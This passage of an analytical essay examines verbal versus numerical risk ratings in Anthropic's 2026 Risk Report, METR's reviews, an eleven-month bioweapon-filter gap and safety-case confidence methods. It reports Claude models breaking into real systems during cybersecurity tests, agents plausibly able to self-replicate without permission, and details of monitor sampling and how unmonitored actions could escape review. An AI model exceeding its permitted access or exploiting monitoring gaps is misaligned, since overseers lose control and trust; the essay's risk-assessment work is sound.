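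METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted "very low" because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR had found a flawed argument, in terms of the argument-failure formula, and then used other evidence to judge the risk without relying on that argument. Ord and colleagues had no comparable evidence for the collider.

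### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, and breaks its argument into eight claims. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic takes each kind of misalignment and multiplies the probability that it occurs by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

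Anthropic uses words instead of numbers in this formula. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in many situations, and "somewhat likely" that the catastrophic harm would be prevented if one did have it. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a model has such misalignment and the harm is not prevented is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%, fifty times lower. Organisations that do define "very unlikely" give it different ranges. The UN's climate panel uses it for anything up to 10%, and the US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%.

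Four arguments support the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Taken separately, two of them lead Anthropic to "unlikely" and two to "somewhat unlikely". Suppose an assessor starts at even odds and takes these words to mean 20% and 35%. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

This is a probability of about 1.8%. But Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if models were good at hiding what they do. If there is a 10% chance that all four arguments fail for this reason, and the assessor would then return to even odds, the probability rises to 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.6%.

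Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's own incidents, a test builder had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Some of the models then broke into real systems.

Anthropic relies on noticing when a model misbehaves, and it hadn't noticed these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. The incidents were therefore evidence about the safety argument itself, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) interprets the higher rating as reflecting uncertainty rather than new evidence. Extra doubt alone wouldn't raise an estimate that was already the mean of the possible values, as in the example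 of the two valves. So either the earlier "very low" was more like a median, or the incidents led Anthropic to consider harm more likely, but nobody can check which without a number.

According to thezvi, "low" was the lowest overall rating that Anthropic's own claims allowed. The company rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a planted backdoor, as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than that part. Anthropic leaves this part out of its main analysis, so if the remaining risk is very low, the detailed analysis covers the smaller part of the total.

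Anthropic also had a Claude model review its draft. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating, and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model first disclosed its conflict of interest. Outside reviewers had less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

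### Eleven months without biological-weapon filters

Anthropic runs filters that block answers that might help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters weren't running on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging, so the usual reviewers never saw the traffic.

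After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk.

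That is fairly reassuring, but the exercises are a weak point. Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors asking for harmful answers. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts were a sample of the 378 flagged ones from exercises, finding nothing wrong with them doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, that more than 30 of the 378 were bad.

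The discovery also made Anthropic less confident in its other safeguards. It now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because it had not considered the contractor platforms in the earlier report.

Closing a known gap reduces the risk, but finding it can raise the estimate of the risk that remains. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁴ per year if its safeguards work as described. If it has missed a gap, the chance is 1% per year. With a 5% chance of a missed gap, the total is

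0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 6×10⁻⁴

If finding one gap raises the chance of another from 5% to 15%, the total becomes

0.85 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.15 × 0.01 ≈ 1.6×10⁻³

This is nearly three times as high, although the developer has learned nothing new about biology or its model's capabilities. Reducing the 10⁻⁴ to zero would lower the total only to 1.5×10⁻³.

An increase from 5% to 15% is easy to justify. Suppose the developer saw a two-thirds chance that its controls never leave gaps and a one-third chance that they leave a gap 15% of the time. Its estimate would be the weighted average, 5%. Finding one gap rules out the first possibility and raises the estimate to 15%, just as one failure of the new valve proved that it had the flaw.

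The table shows how the total depends on both guesses.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe if there is a missed gap | 5% chance of a missed gap | 15% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0×10⁻⁴ | 1.6×10⁻³ | 5.1×10⁻³ |
| 0.1% | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 5.5×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01% | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |

Recent incidents at Anthropic suggest that even 15% may be too low. In April 2026, the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which was accessible without blocking filters for about two weeks. That summer, Anthropic found three of the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of records containing a fourth. A broader scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

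Choosing a row of the table is much harder. A gap that lasts a year without causing a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.01%. By the rule of three, ruling out 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 such gaps.

Within six months of the February report, METR had found one of its four sections inadequate and Anthropic had corrected the rating in another. Four sections are too few to establish a rate of flaws (the 95% interval is 7% to 93%), but the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument that Ord and colleagues use in their first example looks very optimistic for reports of this kind. Nobody has linked either flaw to actual harm.

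### Proposals for stating confidence

A safety case for an AI model often ends with a yes-or-no claim, for example that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk. In their 2025 paper *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues ask how much confidence such a claim deserves. They apply a method from safety engineering to an argument that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. They find it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but think trying could improve the argument.

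For the individual claims, Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. In their version, language models replace all the experts. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Barrett and colleagues also suggest ranking possible objections so that developers investigate the most important ones first.

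An argument can be much less certain than each of its claims. If an argument needs eight claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 66% when they are independent and 60% in the worst case. With independent claims, there is about a one in three chance that the argument needs repair, which is different from a 34% chance of catastrophe.

Feakins and colleagues (2026) object to treating a safety case as a judgement made at release, and would put more effort into keeping it up to date. The filter gap supports their objection. It stayed open for eleven months while Anthropic released several models, and a confidence figure calculated at any of those releases would have been based on the assumption that the filters were running. The developer has to keep checking that the safeguards described in the case are in use.

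Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin when applying them. The margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in a model's capabilities, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and it allows risk estimates in words as well as in numbers.

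A margin on the main estimate may not be enough. Suppose the limit is 10⁻³ per year and the developer in the illustration uses a tenfold margin, which its main estimate of 10⁻⁴ just meets. Its total is 6×10⁻⁴ if the chance of a missed gap is 5%, but rises to 1.6×10⁻³, above the limit, if the chance is 15%. A thousandfold margin on the main estimate wouldn't help then, because the missed gap alone contributes 1.5×10⁻³. To stay within the limit, the developer has to reduce the chance of a missed gap to below about 9% or make a gap less dangerous.

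### What other developers publish

Other developers mostly report whether a model has reached a threshold. According to FutureSearch (2026), the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists two thresholds for automated AI research as "CCL not reached", where CCL stands for critical capability level. A model just below a threshold gets the same result as one far below it, and the result doesn't include the probability that it is wrong. The Next Web found no other developer that had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards.

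METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start running copies of themselves without permission on a small scale, but thought they couldn't have made such operations very hard to shut down. This conclusion is also in words, but METR specified the event and how far the agents could have got.

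OpenAI has published numerical forecasts for more ordinary failures, such as the rates of misbehaviour it predicted for GPT-5.4. Its researchers could measure how wrong each forecast was and look for the cause, which nobody could have done with a forecast of "very low".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside auditors can verify much yet, because AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that evidence could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

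### Words or numbers

Calculating a probability exposes assumptions that a verbal estimate leaves out. Anthropic considers some kinds of catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated", partly because it monitors its models' actions. According to thezvi, one of its monitors checks a 25% sample of the steps in which a coding agent might do something with real consequences. A second stage filters out false alarms, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. If this stage keeps half of the true alarms, each harmful step has a 12.5% chance of reaching a human reviewer. The chance that at least one does is 49% for five independent attempts and 93% for twenty.

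The real chances may be higher because another monitor covers more of the traffic, but they would be lower if the model could tell which actions Anthropic doesn't monitor. Whether harm is "likely" to be prevented depends on how many attempts causing harm takes, which a critic can now dispute.

The debate over automated research also shows how a numerical threshold can reveal a disagreement that a verbal estimate hides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was "low" in July. But Anthropic also has a numerical early-warning threshold, AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said it hadn't reached this threshold, while METR thought it plausible that it had.

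The case against numbers is that they can make guesses look like measurements. Nobody has data to support the 1% in the filter illustration, yet a total of 1.6×10⁻³ looks like the result of a careful calculation. People may also quote a number without its error band or its assumptions, and a developer with a limit to meet can choose inputs that bring the total below it. Publishing error bands doesn't help if they are too narrow, as they were in the 1975 reactor study.

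But critics could identify what was wrong with that study because Rasmussen's team had published its inputs. A range reduces the risk of false precision and still lets critics find errors. In the filter illustration, the estimates in the full table range from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200 per year. A developer that published such a range would have to admit how little it knows, and readers would see that most of the uncertainty comes from how dangerous a missed gap would be.

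When a risk is rated only in words, it can be hard to tell whether two assessors disagree. After reading the August report, thezvi was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", one step above Anthropic's rating. Thezvi and Anthropic may disagree about the danger, or they may have the same probability in mind and use different words for it.
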